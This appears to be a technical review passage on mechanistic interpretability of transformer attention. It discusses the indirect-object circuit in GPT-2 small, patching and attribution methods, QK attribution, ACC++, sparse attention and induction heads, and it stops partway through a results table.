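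Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers choose "Mary". They patched the routes from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, and the logit difference dropped significantly for four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once also shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" toward the first "John". They call these S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject of the sentence. They patched only the queries. They didn't patch the values because the name movers seemed simply to copy their input, or the keys because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are weaker evidence than patching the values and keys would have given.

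At the final token, the S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They provide two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where that name first appears. To separate the signals, the researchers built prompts that changed one or both, and patched in the heads' outputs from those prompts. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
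|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When both signals are reversed, the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it. The typical odds go from about 35 to 1 in favor of "Mary" to about 24 to 1 in favor of "John". A sum with weights of 2.31 for the position signal and 0.99 for the name signal approximates all six results, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. The position signal is more than twice as strong. It seems to encode relative position, since lengthening the text before the sentence barely changed the result. These patches replaced the heads' entire outputs, so the numbers include effects through any routes that bypass the name movers' queries.

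The S-inhibition heads never read the first "John" directly, so something else must supply its position. By patching the values of the S-inhibition heads, the researchers traced this signal to two groups of heads at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend to the earlier occurrence of the same name, and induction heads attend to the token after it. Altering only the position signal from these groups caused a drop at least 88% as large as altering it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8% of that effect, so the model mostly passes along the position of the name it should avoid rather than the name itself.

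The full circuit contains 26 heads. It keeps 87% of the model's logit difference when the researchers replace the outputs of all other heads with averages from the contrast prompts. They also used the circuit to find that repeating both names could make the model fail. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time with "Mary had a good day" inserted before the last sentence, compared with 0.4% in a control with an extra mention of the subject. Wang and colleagues did not study the MLPs, although the model can't do the task without those after the first layer. They also don't fully understand why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", which is another question about token selection.

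### What a frozen graph of this sentence would omit

A frozen graph of the sentence would include the name movers' copying. "Mary" would have a strong route to the output "Mary" because its attention weight is large, and the first "John" would have a weak route to the output "John" because its weight is small. The graph would not explain why the weights differ.

The graph might also include part of the path that begins with the repetition. Features at the second "John" could pass information through the S-inhibition heads' OV circuits to the final token. But the next step goes into the name movers' queries, where a frozen graph has no edges. Unless the information also affects the logits or an MLP feature, pruning would remove the whole chain. The graph would then make the sentence look like simple copying and omit how the model ruled out "John".

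If the model had instead copied both names and deleted one, the graph would show the deletion as a negative contribution to "John". Frozen graphs can therefore explain that solution much better than the one the model uses, even though both produce the same answer. In the patching experiments, reversing the S-inhibition heads' signals changes the logit difference by 6.7, and the graph has no edge for the route responsible for most of that effect. The circuit above describes an average over many prompts, and the heads involved can vary between prompts.

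### Dependence on the contrast prompt

Patching can only detect mechanisms that differ between the two prompts. If both prompts should be completed with a name, the experiment won't explain how the model predicts that a name comes next. Nanda sees this as an advantage, because it isolates one mechanism from the many that run at the same time, but also as a limit on what the results mean.

For example, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model completes with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered that rate to 82.5%, and adding it to the input of head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. Patching the heads from a prompt with a different number left the rate at about 88%. The researchers suggest that these heads recognize that the token is a number, which the patch doesn't change because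 it is true of both prompts.

They recommend treating the set of prompts as part of the hypothesis, so that nobody mistakes a result for a claim about all text. Using several contrasts also helps, as it did in separating the name and position signals. Neither practice has become standard. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers typically report a circuit as a single fixed object, even though the circuit they find depends on the threshold, the measure, the direction of patching and the data. Names such as "name mover" call for the same caution. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, warns that heads can behave quite differently on broad text than on a specific dataset.

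### Compensation by other heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Much of the compensation came from eight heads they call backup name movers, four of which had already behaved much like name movers. The heads that normally lower the right name's logit also lowered it less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it. A researcher who relied on removal alone might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

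Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Nanda notes that models trained without dropout also seem to have some redundancy, though less, and that the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

Path patching partly solves this problem. When it measures a head's direct effect on the logits, it holds the other heads constant so they cannot compensate, which is how it identified the name movers. But when the receiver is a query, the last run recomputes all later heads, so the measured effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers' queries is what remains after any compensation.

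Another way to look for parts missing from the circuit is to remove the same heads from it and from the full model, then compare the results. Wang and colleagues found little discrepancy when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is good evidence about how the intact model usually solves the task, but it doesn't include everything the model can use.

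### Averaging over positions

Automated circuit searches often add up a connection's effects across all token positions. This is a poor fit for attention, because a head attends from one position to another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two resulting errors: positive and negative effects at different positions can cancel, and a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one that is crucial at a single position.

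On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, preventing cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when only the data sample changed. Correcting the other error changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for a different sample.

Their solution, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each connection separately at each position. It extends edge attribution patching, a faster method from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). That method multiplies the difference between a sender's two activations by the gradient at the receiver:

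g(u→v) = (z_u* − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v M(x)

Here z_u and z_u* are the sender's outputs on the original and contrast prompts, and M is now the measure of behavior. The formula works only within one position. To connect positions, Haklay and colleagues add separate edges for values, keys and queries. For each edge, they calculate the head's new output with one vector replaced, then use a gradient to estimate the effect on the answer. They keep the attention weights fixed for value edges and recompute them for key and query edges.

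Prompts of different lengths pose a further difficulty, because the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. The researchers divide each prompt into labeled spans, such as "subject", and combine scores by span. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can write and apply these labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", circuits that distinguish token positions needed orders of magnitude fewer edges to be as faithful as ordinary ones. The method requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt.

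### Gradient shortcuts and saturated attention

Patching every component separately takes a lot of compute. On a 1,024-token prompt, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, and each needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda roughly estimates that this is 30,000 times faster than patching them separately.

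On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found the estimates good for head outputs, queries, keys, values and patterns, but bad for whole residual streams and the first MLP. *AtP* tested the method on a prompt asking Pythia-12B for Barcelona's country. Many of the queries and keys that the method missed changed the attention weights a great deal, which suggests saturation.

The correction in *AtP* recomputes the softmax and uses gradients only for what follows. For a query, it combines the query from the contrast prompt with the original keys to get a new pattern, and estimates the effect as

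Î = (A_patched − A_orig)ᵀ ∂L/∂A

In the earlier example of a saturated head, this gives the true effect, which the ordinary gradient missed almost entirely. Keys work similarly, and correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt, the correction removed most of the misses among attention components. The position-aware method avoids the same problem because it also recomputes the attention weights before using a gradient.

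The correction covers only the softmax right after the patched query or key. If the effect then passes through another head's attention, the estimate still relies on that head's gradient. Large positive and negative effects can also nearly cancel, so a small error in either hides the component. *AtP* counters this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the estimates. It uses the estimates to choose candidates, which researchers then check with real patches.

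Another failure comes from the choice of measure. KL divergence, a common measure of how much the model's predictions have changed, is at its minimum of zero before any patch. Its gradient there is also zero, so every component appears to have no effect. The 2023 paper on edge attribution patching avoided this by using task-specific measures, such as the logit difference.

### Tracing routes without patching

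*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that traces queries, keys and values without any intervention. It uses one ordinary run of the model and needs no gradients or trained substitute for the MLPs. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so each attention score can be split into contributions from those components. UNPACK works backward from the answer's logit. At each head, it divides the credit among source tokens, then among the components that supplied the query, key and value, until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

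The researchers tested UNPACK on 100 indirect-object prompts. For each of the three name movers, they ranked earlier heads by their contribution to its query. An S-inhibition head appeared in all 300 cases, with a median rank of 1. UNPACK also recovered the routes from duplicate-token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads' values in at least 95% of cases. It found these connections from single runs, whereas Wang and colleagues had found them using hundreds of pairs of prompts.

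Leaving out the query and value branches made the results much worse. In the best version with all three branches, "Mary" or its equivalent received the most credit on 97% of prompts. With only the key branch, it did so on 21%. This comparison removes two branches at once, so it doesn't show how much the query branch contributes by itself.

UNPACK divides credit equally among the query, key and value branches. This equal split is a design choice, so a query's total credit does not measure how much the query mattered. Rankings within a branch are more informative, but a user has to know which branch to examine. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that when they combine all branches, MLPs and early heads can accumulate high scores just because many paths pass through them.

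UNPACK measures what a model computed on a prompt, not what it would compute after a change, and the UNPACK paper presents the method as a complement to patching. A separate test on ordinary text removed individual components' contributions to later attention layers in five Pythia models. Among components within a layer, the resulting damage had an average rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.86 with the underlying scores. This supports the scores for single connections, but it doesn't test the credit assigned to long paths.

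A component's contribution can differ from its effect because of how attention works. If a component raises every token's score by the same amount, softmax leaves the attention pattern unchanged. UNPACK's scores for single connections account for this, but its formula for passing credit backward uses the raw contributions, so the component could still receive credit. Contribution and effect can also differ when other parts of the model compensate for a removed component. The three name movers contribute more to the right answer than any other heads, yet removing all of them reduces the logit difference by only 5%.

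## Tracing attention scores back to their causes

UNPACK splits an attention score among the components that wrote to the residual stream, which identifies the heads and MLPs responsible but not the information they supplied. One MLP can write many features to the same position, and perhaps only one of them matters to a given head. Several groups have therefore divided scores further, into features or single directions, and some have added the results to attribution graphs.

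### Pairs of features

Before softmax, the attention score for positions t and s is x_tᵀ W_QK x_s, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays fixed. Kamath and colleagues use this property in a method they call QK attribution. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, which lets them write the stream at each position as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error:

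x_t = Σ_i a_i(t) f_i + b + e_t

Here a_i(t) is the activation of feature i at position t, and f_i is its decoder vector. Substituting this sum for both vectors and multiplying out gives

score(t, s) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i(t) a_j(s) f_iᵀ W_QK f_j + (terms with a bias or an error on at least one side)

The terms sum exactly to the score, and the researchers rank them by size. If the model normalizes the stream before computing queries and keys, the researchers first apply a linear version of the normalization to the feature vectors.

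Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt asks for a color and a head at the final position attends to the word "green". An "asks for a color" feature at the final position has activation 2, a "color word" feature at "green" has activation 3, and the W_QK weight between them is 0.4, so the pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.4 = 2.4 to the attention score. The same query feature paired with a "start of a sentence" feature contributes −1.0, the query-side bias paired with "color word" contributes 0.6, and all other terms contribute 0.5, for a total score of 2.5. The bias term raises the head's score for color words on any prompt, and the largest term raises it much more when the prompt asks for a color.

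Ge, Zhu and colleagues had already combined sparse autoencoders with transcoders to make a model's OV and MLP computations strictly linear, and split query–key interactions into features, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). According to Kamath and colleagues, the closest earlier work relied on the heads that Wang and colleagues had found by hand for the indirect-object task. To explain an arbitrary edge in a graph, a researcher needs another way to find which heads matter.

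### Which heads carried an edge

A graph built with transcoders doesn't supply this information, because each edge sums over paths through different heads, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers the edge spans. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features at every layer, so that no edge spans more than one attention layer. They tried three ways of doing this and settled on autoencoders trained on the whole residual stream at each layer. With the other two, a transcoder-like substitute for attention layers and autoencoders trained on attention outputs, errors accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

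In the resulting graph, an edge between features in adjacent layers has one part that passes through attention, one that passes through the MLP and one that stays in the residual stream. The attention part is

Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) A_h(p_t, p_s)

where s and t are now the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their decoder vectors, p_s and p_t are their positions, O_h V_h is the OV circuit of head h, and A_h is its attention pattern. Each head's term in this sum is its head loading. An edge of 0.2 that results from +3 in one head and −2.8 in another now shows both numbers.

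A graph built with autoencoders on the residual stream may explain an attention step better than a transcoder graph does, but explain the next MLP step worse. A transcoder makes the path through an MLP linear, whereas a residual-stream autoencoder leaves the original nonlinear MLP in place, so researchers have to estimate the MLP's part of the edge with gradients. Kamath and colleagues warn that the resulting attributions could be hard to interpret or hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

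A researcher using the method picks an edge that crosses positions, finds the heads with the largest loadings, and reads their QK attributions for those two positions. Kamath and colleagues used this method to examine, for example, how Claude 3.5 Haiku matches "yellow" with "banana" when it checks a statement. The loadings still treat the attention weight as a constant. The features in a QK attribution appear beside the edge they help explain but have no edge leading into it, so a feature that matters only through a query can still look unimportant in the graph.

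### Earlier attempts at Anthropic

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several earlier experiments, which they ask readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They were looking for units of attention simpler than heads. Their most ambitious attempt was an attention replacement layer with many more heads than the original, trained to produce the same output from the same input. A training penalty favors heads with simple QK and OV circuits. If this had worked well, each new head's circuits would have shown both where it reads and what it copies. They found some heads that linked particular words and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy and the training was difficult. They then turned to narrower experiments.

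One of these was the multi-token transcoder. Each of its features has an encoder that reads the stream at source positions, a set of weights over the original model's heads, and a decoder that writes at the destination. If z_i(s) is the encoder's output for feature i at position s, the feature's activation at position t is

Σ_s (Σ_h w_ih A_h(t, s)) z_i(s)

Each feature's weights w_ih stay the same on every prompt, whereas the head loadings in a graph are specific to a single edge. The researchers trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. But because the patterns A_h come directly from the original model, the transcoder can show which heads' patterns a feature uses but not how the heads compute them.

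Autoencoders trained on attention outputs have the same limitation, because those outputs are computed after the attention pattern. Adding the autoencoders' features to attribution graphs showed the layer and position of each attention step, but Jermyn and colleagues found this less useful than they had expected, since the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. They concluded that, of the methods they had tried by then, only the replacement layer could even in principle explain how attention patterns form.

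They then began work on QK diagonalization, which tries to reconstruct the patterns themselves. One encoder turns a head's query into a set of query features, and another turns its keys into the same number of key features. Each query feature interacts only with its own partner:

score(t, s) ≈ Σ_i q_i(t) k_i(s)

The method applies softmax to these scores and trains the encoders to match the head's real attention pattern. Because each feature has one partner, the number of interactions grows linearly with the number of features.

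In the simplest version, where q_i and k_i are single numbers, Jermyn and colleagues struggled to match the attention patterns closely with few active features. About a thousand induction features made nearly all of the contribution, however many features the researchers added. Some of these were specific, such as one for surnames and one for words about directions. The researchers suspected that a reasonable number of such simple features may be unable to model how patterns form, and they moved on to features with several dimensions. This failure gives some reason for caution about QK attribution, because the few largest pairs of features may explain a pattern incompletely if it depends on many interactions at once.

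### Removing signals until a head looks away

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that improves on the earlier attention-causal communication (ACC) and doesn't use trained features. When a head attends strongly to a token, ACC++ looks for a small set of signals whose removal would stop the head from attending strongly to it. The method needs only one run of the model and no contrast prompt.

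The method begins with the singular value decomposition of the QK matrix:

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

The score then becomes Σ_k σ_k (x_tᵀ u_k)(v_kᵀ x_s). Each term pairs a direction the head reads on the query side with one it reads on the key side, weighted by σ_k. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such pairs. Franco and colleagues define a candidate signal as whatever one earlier component wrote along one of these directions. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small comes after 108 heads, nine MLPs and the embedding, so it has about 7,500 candidates on the query side.

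ACC++ then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute how much each candidate contributes to the score of every token the head could read.
2. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight of the chosen token.
3. Remove the highest-ranked candidates one at a time, recomputing the softmax after each, until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. Do the same for the key side, removing each signal from all the readable tokens at once.
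5. Repeat the procedure for the heads that supplied the removed signals, and so on back through the model.

The ranking in step 2 uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient while all the scores grow from zero to their actual values. Let c_ij be candidate i's contribution to the score of token j, and let p(r) be the attention weights when every score is multiplied by r. Apart from a constant, the estimate for the chosen token s is

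IG_i = ∫₀¹ p_s(r) [c_is − Σ_j p_j(r) c_ij] dr

The bracket compares how much the candidate adds to the chosen token's score with how much it adds to the average token's score. A candidate that raises every score equally gets zero, but it could still get backward credit in UNPACK.

Averaging gradients along the path also deals with saturation. In the earlier two-token example with a score of 8, the ordinary gradient gives an estimate of only 0.003 for the feature's effect on the first token's weight. Integrated gradients give 0.4997, which is the true change from 0.5 to 0.9997.

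The threshold is k/d, where d is the number of tokens the head could read and k is a constant between 1.5 and 2.5. Franco and colleagues chose this range by looking for a bend in the distribution of attention weights, which they acknowledge is a rule of thumb. They used 2.5 for the indirect-object task. With 15 readable tokens, uniform attention would give each token a weight of 0.067, and the method would remove signals until the weight fell below 0.167. A lower threshold produces a larger graph.

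The table shows the average number of edges in the circuits for the indirect-object task, and the share of signals that counted as interpretable.

| Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The drop from 7,086 edges to 215 is between circuits found by two versions of the method, not between the whole model and a circuit. Much of the drop comes from using the real softmax instead of ACC's linear approximation, which let in unnecessary components. The smaller circuits matched reference circuits from earlier studies about as well as the larger ones did. Removing or strengthening the selected signals also changed task performance more than doing the same to random signals.

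The percentages in the last column are based on a fairly low standard. A language model wrote a description of each signal from the 40 text excerpts that matched it best. A judge, also a language model, then decided whether the description fitted each of 40 excerpts, half of them chosen at random. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the matching excerpts than for the random ones. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 small, 0.65 for Pythia-160M and 0.60 for Gemma-2 2B, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. More than two thirds of the signals in Gemma-2 2B, by far the largest of the three models, failed even this test. That result is discouraging, but three models from different families are too few to show that signals get harder to interpret as models grow.

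### Different circuits for different prompts

Because ACC++ traces one prompt at a time, Franco and colleagues could check whether a model always performs the indirect-object task the same way. They measured how many edges and directions the circuits for different prompts shared, and grouped similar circuits. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the right name came before or after the repeated name. Pythia-160M's circuits formed more and smaller groups, which followed the wording of the prompt.

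The difference in GPT-2 small extends to head 9.9, one of the name movers that Wang and colleagues identified. The signals feeding its query point in partly opposite directions for the two groups of prompts. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the automatic description calls "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the word that carries it. This can't work when the right name comes first, and on those prompts the head responds to signals with vaguer descriptions, about words in parallel or repeated structures.

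The circuit that Wang and colleagues described therefore seems to average over at least two ways of choosing the name. The evidence that the signals differ is stronger than the evidence for what they mean, which depends on descriptions that a language model wrote. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts also grouped first by name order and then by language.

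ACC++ doesn't trace causes back through MLPs. If an MLP supplied the signal that made a head attend to "Kelly", the circuit includes the MLP but not what caused it to write the signal. A frozen transcoder graph can trace causes through the MLP, but it doesn't explain why the head attended to "Kelly".

The method handles rotary position embeddings by applying the rotations to the residual stream vectors, so that one QK matrix works for all distances. This keeps the scores exact, but the rotation changes the size of each component's contribution, and position never appears as a separate cause.

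### Features chosen in advance

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that a researcher suspects a head of using. They collect pairs of queries and keys that match in this property and pairs that don't, keep everything else the same, and subtract the averages:

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

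The singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions that encode the property in the queries and in the keys. Projecting a query onto these directions splits each attention score into a part due to the property and a remainder.

The researchers first tested the method on small attention heads that they had trained to match two known variables. It recovered the right number of dimensions for each variable as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few, the variables shared dimensions and the method could not separate them.

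They then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles, took up a single dimension. Swapping two tokens' coordinates in this five-dimensional space moved far more attention from one token to the other than a swap in a random five-dimensional space did. The swap didn't move all the attention, so the heads must also use something else.

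That remainder shows how much of a score the proposed explanation doesn't account for, but the method gives no indication of what the missing property might be. It suits questions where researchers already have a hypothesis, such as how models keep track of which object is in which box.

### Training a model to attend to less

The number of heads behind each edge is partly a fact about the model, so another approach is to change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, add a gate to every pair of tokens in every head. The gate is open with a probability that depends on the query and key, and the head ignores the token if the gate is closed:

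gate(t, s) ~ Bernoulli(σ(q_tᵀ k_s))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Further training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's text predictions almost as good as before. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44%. GPT-2's prediction loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50, and OLMo's from 2.24 to 2.29.

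The researchers then built attribution graphs for the original and the retrained GPT-2, using cross-layer transcoders. To find how much of an edge depends on a particular head, they subtracted the contribution of all the paths that avoid it. This requires a separate calculation for each head or pair of tokens, except where a gate is closed, because a closed gate contributes exactly zero. The time per graph fell from several hours to several minutes. Across ten graphs, the components needed to account for 90% of an edge in the retrained model included, on average, 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original.

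On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five query–key pairs in the retrained model carried 80% of the connection between "large" and "small", compared with more than forty heads in the original model. With so few pairs, the researchers could trace which features affected each query and key. Features for "opposite" and "large" mainly affected the keys, while features for the punctuation at the final position affected the queries.

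Draye and colleagues regard this as agreeing with what Kamath and colleagues found for a similar prompt in French, but the agreement is only partial, since "opposite" features acted on the query side in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two models may solve the problem differently, but retraining could also have changed the mechanism, because a model with a similar prediction loss doesn't necessarily reach its answers in the same way. This possibility matters much more for explaining an existing model than for building a more interpretable one. Draye and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on sequences of only 64 tokens and OLMo on sequences of 512, and they leave open how well the method would work for tasks that need dense or long-range attention.

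### Replacing the attention layers

A team at Fudan University has had more success with an idea close to Anthropic's replacement layer. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace each attention layer with thousands of small units called Lorsa heads, after "low-rank sparse attention". Each unit reads one direction from the tokens it attends to and writes one direction to the stream. Its activation at position t is

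z_t = Σ_s A_ts w_vᵀ x_s

where A is the unit's own attention pattern and w_v is the direction it reads. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replaced the 32 heads of each layer, and only the 128 most active ones wrote to the stream at any position.

The researchers wanted the QK side to have one dimension too, but performance dropped significantly as they reduced it. Instead, they kept QK circuits at their original size and made groups of units share them, which left 256 different QK circuits per layer. Jermyn and colleagues had run into similar trouble with their simplest QK features, so evidence from two quite different methods suggests that where a head attends usually depends on several dimensions.

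*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combined Lorsa units with transcoders to study Leela Chess Zero. Three chess players rated how consistently features responded to the same kind of situation. Lorsa features scored 3.73 out of 5, transcoder features 4.15 and ordinary neurons 2.05.

To compute each edge in these chess graphs, the researchers removed one feature, let the rest of the model run normally and measured the relative change in a later feature. Because the model recomputes its attention, these edges include the pattern and interaction terms that a standard attribution graph leaves out by freezing attention. However, each edge combines those terms with the content term in one number.

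For language models, the Fudan team calls the combination of Lorsa units and transcoders a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users build attribution graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, the small model in the announcement by Lin and colleagues. For each attention unit, the site lists the individual features and the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention. This comes closest to a single graph that explains both what a model copies and why it attends to particular positions.

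The explanation applies to the replacement units, though. He et al. trained them to reproduce an attention layer's output, not its attention patterns, and found that the units' QK circuits weren't just copies of the original heads' circuits. A unit could therefore produce the right output while attending for a different reason than the original heads.

### What the repairs leave open

**Competition between tokens.** For any two tokens s and u that a head could read from position t, the attention weights satisfy

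log(A_ts / A_tu) = score(t, s) − score(t, u)

If the prompt in the earlier example contained a second color word with the same activation, the contributions of 2.4 and 0.6 would appear in both words' scores, so they would not explain why the head attended more to "green". A researcher can subtract one token's QK attributions from the other's, which cancels the equal terms and leaves the ones that made the difference, but has to choose which token to compare with "green". In a long prompt, hundreds of tokens with low scores can together receive a large share of the attention, and no comparison between two tokens would show this.

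If 100 features are active at each position, one attention score has 102 × 102, or 10,404, pairwise terms, counting the bias and error on each side. A 50-token prompt in a model with 144 heads has 183,600 scores, and so about 1.9 billion terms. Head loadings reduce the number of scores worth examining but not the number of terms in each. ACC++ avoids the squaring by splitting only one side at a time, but it doesn't directly show which signals on the two sides match.

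A behavior can be spread over several heads, so the QK attribution of one head may contain only part of the reason for it, mixed with terms that serve other purposes. About a quarter of the Lorsa units that He and colleagues trained correspond to several original heads. Jermyn and colleagues found that multi-token transcoders needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy when each feature could use only one head. An autoencoder trained on two layers' attention values together needed about half as many active features as separate autoencoders for each layer, which suggests that some units also extend across layers. In one experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to change the model's answer. When they froze the other heads' patterns, altering fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that the other heads had been compensating.

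Reconstruction errors affect an attention score more than they would a sum, because the score is a product of query and key terms. If features account for 80% of what a head reads from the query position and 80% of what it reads from the key position, pairs of features account for only 64% of the score, and the other 36% involves at least one error term. ACC++ has no error terms because it works with the model's own components and weights, but many of the signals it finds have no clear description.

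## Induction and in-context copying

When a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, a language model tends to predict "Dursley". Induction heads make this kind of prediction. Before attribution graphs existed, researchers had worked out how these heads find the right token, so a frozen-attention graph of induction can be compared with a known mechanism.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. If B followed A the first time, then at the second A the head must attend to B (prefix matching) and raise the logit of B (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict B just by knowing that B often follows A.

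Prefix matching depends on the QK circuit and copying on the OV circuit, and a head can have one property without the other. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but lowered the logits of the tokens they attended to. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also measures "anti-induction", in which a head attends to the earlier A itself and retrieves information that helps predict the token before it.

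### The two-step circuit

A single head in the first layer can't perform induction. Its attention score for B depends only on the residual stream at the second A and at B, and B's embedding contains no information about the token before it.

An earlier head has to add this information. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the stream, in directions separate from those for the current token. At B, it leaves a mark meaning "the token before me was A". Let e_A and e_B be the two tokens' embeddings and let m_A be the mark, which is e_A after passing through the previous-token head's OV matrices. The induction head's score for B is then

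score = e_Aᵀ W_QK e_B + e_Aᵀ W_QK m_A

In the simplest version of the circuit, the second term determines where the head attends. It is large when the mark on the earlier token matches the current token, whatever that token is. The head then copies B through its OV circuit. Olsson and colleagues use the term K-composition when one head's output becomes part of another head's key.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the previous-token head's mark adds 6 to B's attention score and that 20 other tokens each have a score of 0. B then receives an attention weight of 0.953, but without the mark it would receive 1/21, or 0.048. Almost all of the copying depends on the previous-token head, but the induction head doesn't copy the mark, so a frozen graph contains no edge for this influence.

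Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism, which works through the queries. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the steps of both mechanisms.

| Step | Composition through keys | Composition through queries |
|---|---|---|
| The first head attends to | the previous token | an earlier copy of the current token |
| It writes | that token's identity | that copy's position |
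| The induction head's query contains | the current token | the position of the earlier copy |
| Its key contains | the mark left by the first head | each token's own position |

In the second mechanism, the induction head shifts the earlier copy's position forward by one and attends to the token there. This requires a model that adds position embeddings to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. The induction head can copy the same token with the same weight in both mechanisms, in which case its contribution to a frozen graph would look the same.

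### Evidence for the keys, queries and values

Olsson and colleagues tested the importance of the keys by changing the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here α is a number that each head learns. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads, and they barely develop in-context learning, measured as the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. With the mixed keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training. Since the change affected only the keys, this is strong evidence that ordinary one-layer models lacked information about the previous token in their keys.

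The researchers also removed individual heads from small models, in more than 50,000 tests. In attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. In their main results, however, they recorded the attention patterns first and kept them fixed while removing each head. This method measures a head's effect on the output and on later values, but not on later keys or queries. It suits induction heads, but it hides most of what a previous-token head does, for the same reason a frozen graph does.

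In a comment published with the Olsson paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a more direct test of attention. Scherlis and colleagues replaced the attention scores in two-layer models with idealized versions and compared the result with removing the head. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution to the loss, so that step was almost as simple as the theory suggests. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token of the text when there were none, recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The matching step was therefore more complicated than the theory suggests.

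*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separately tests the query, key and value inputs to the two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. On tokens after which induction is especially useful, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The researchers then sent the unrelated text only along the paths that a hypothesis treats as unimportant. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should fall by the full 0.053, back to 0.160.

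| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-step circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
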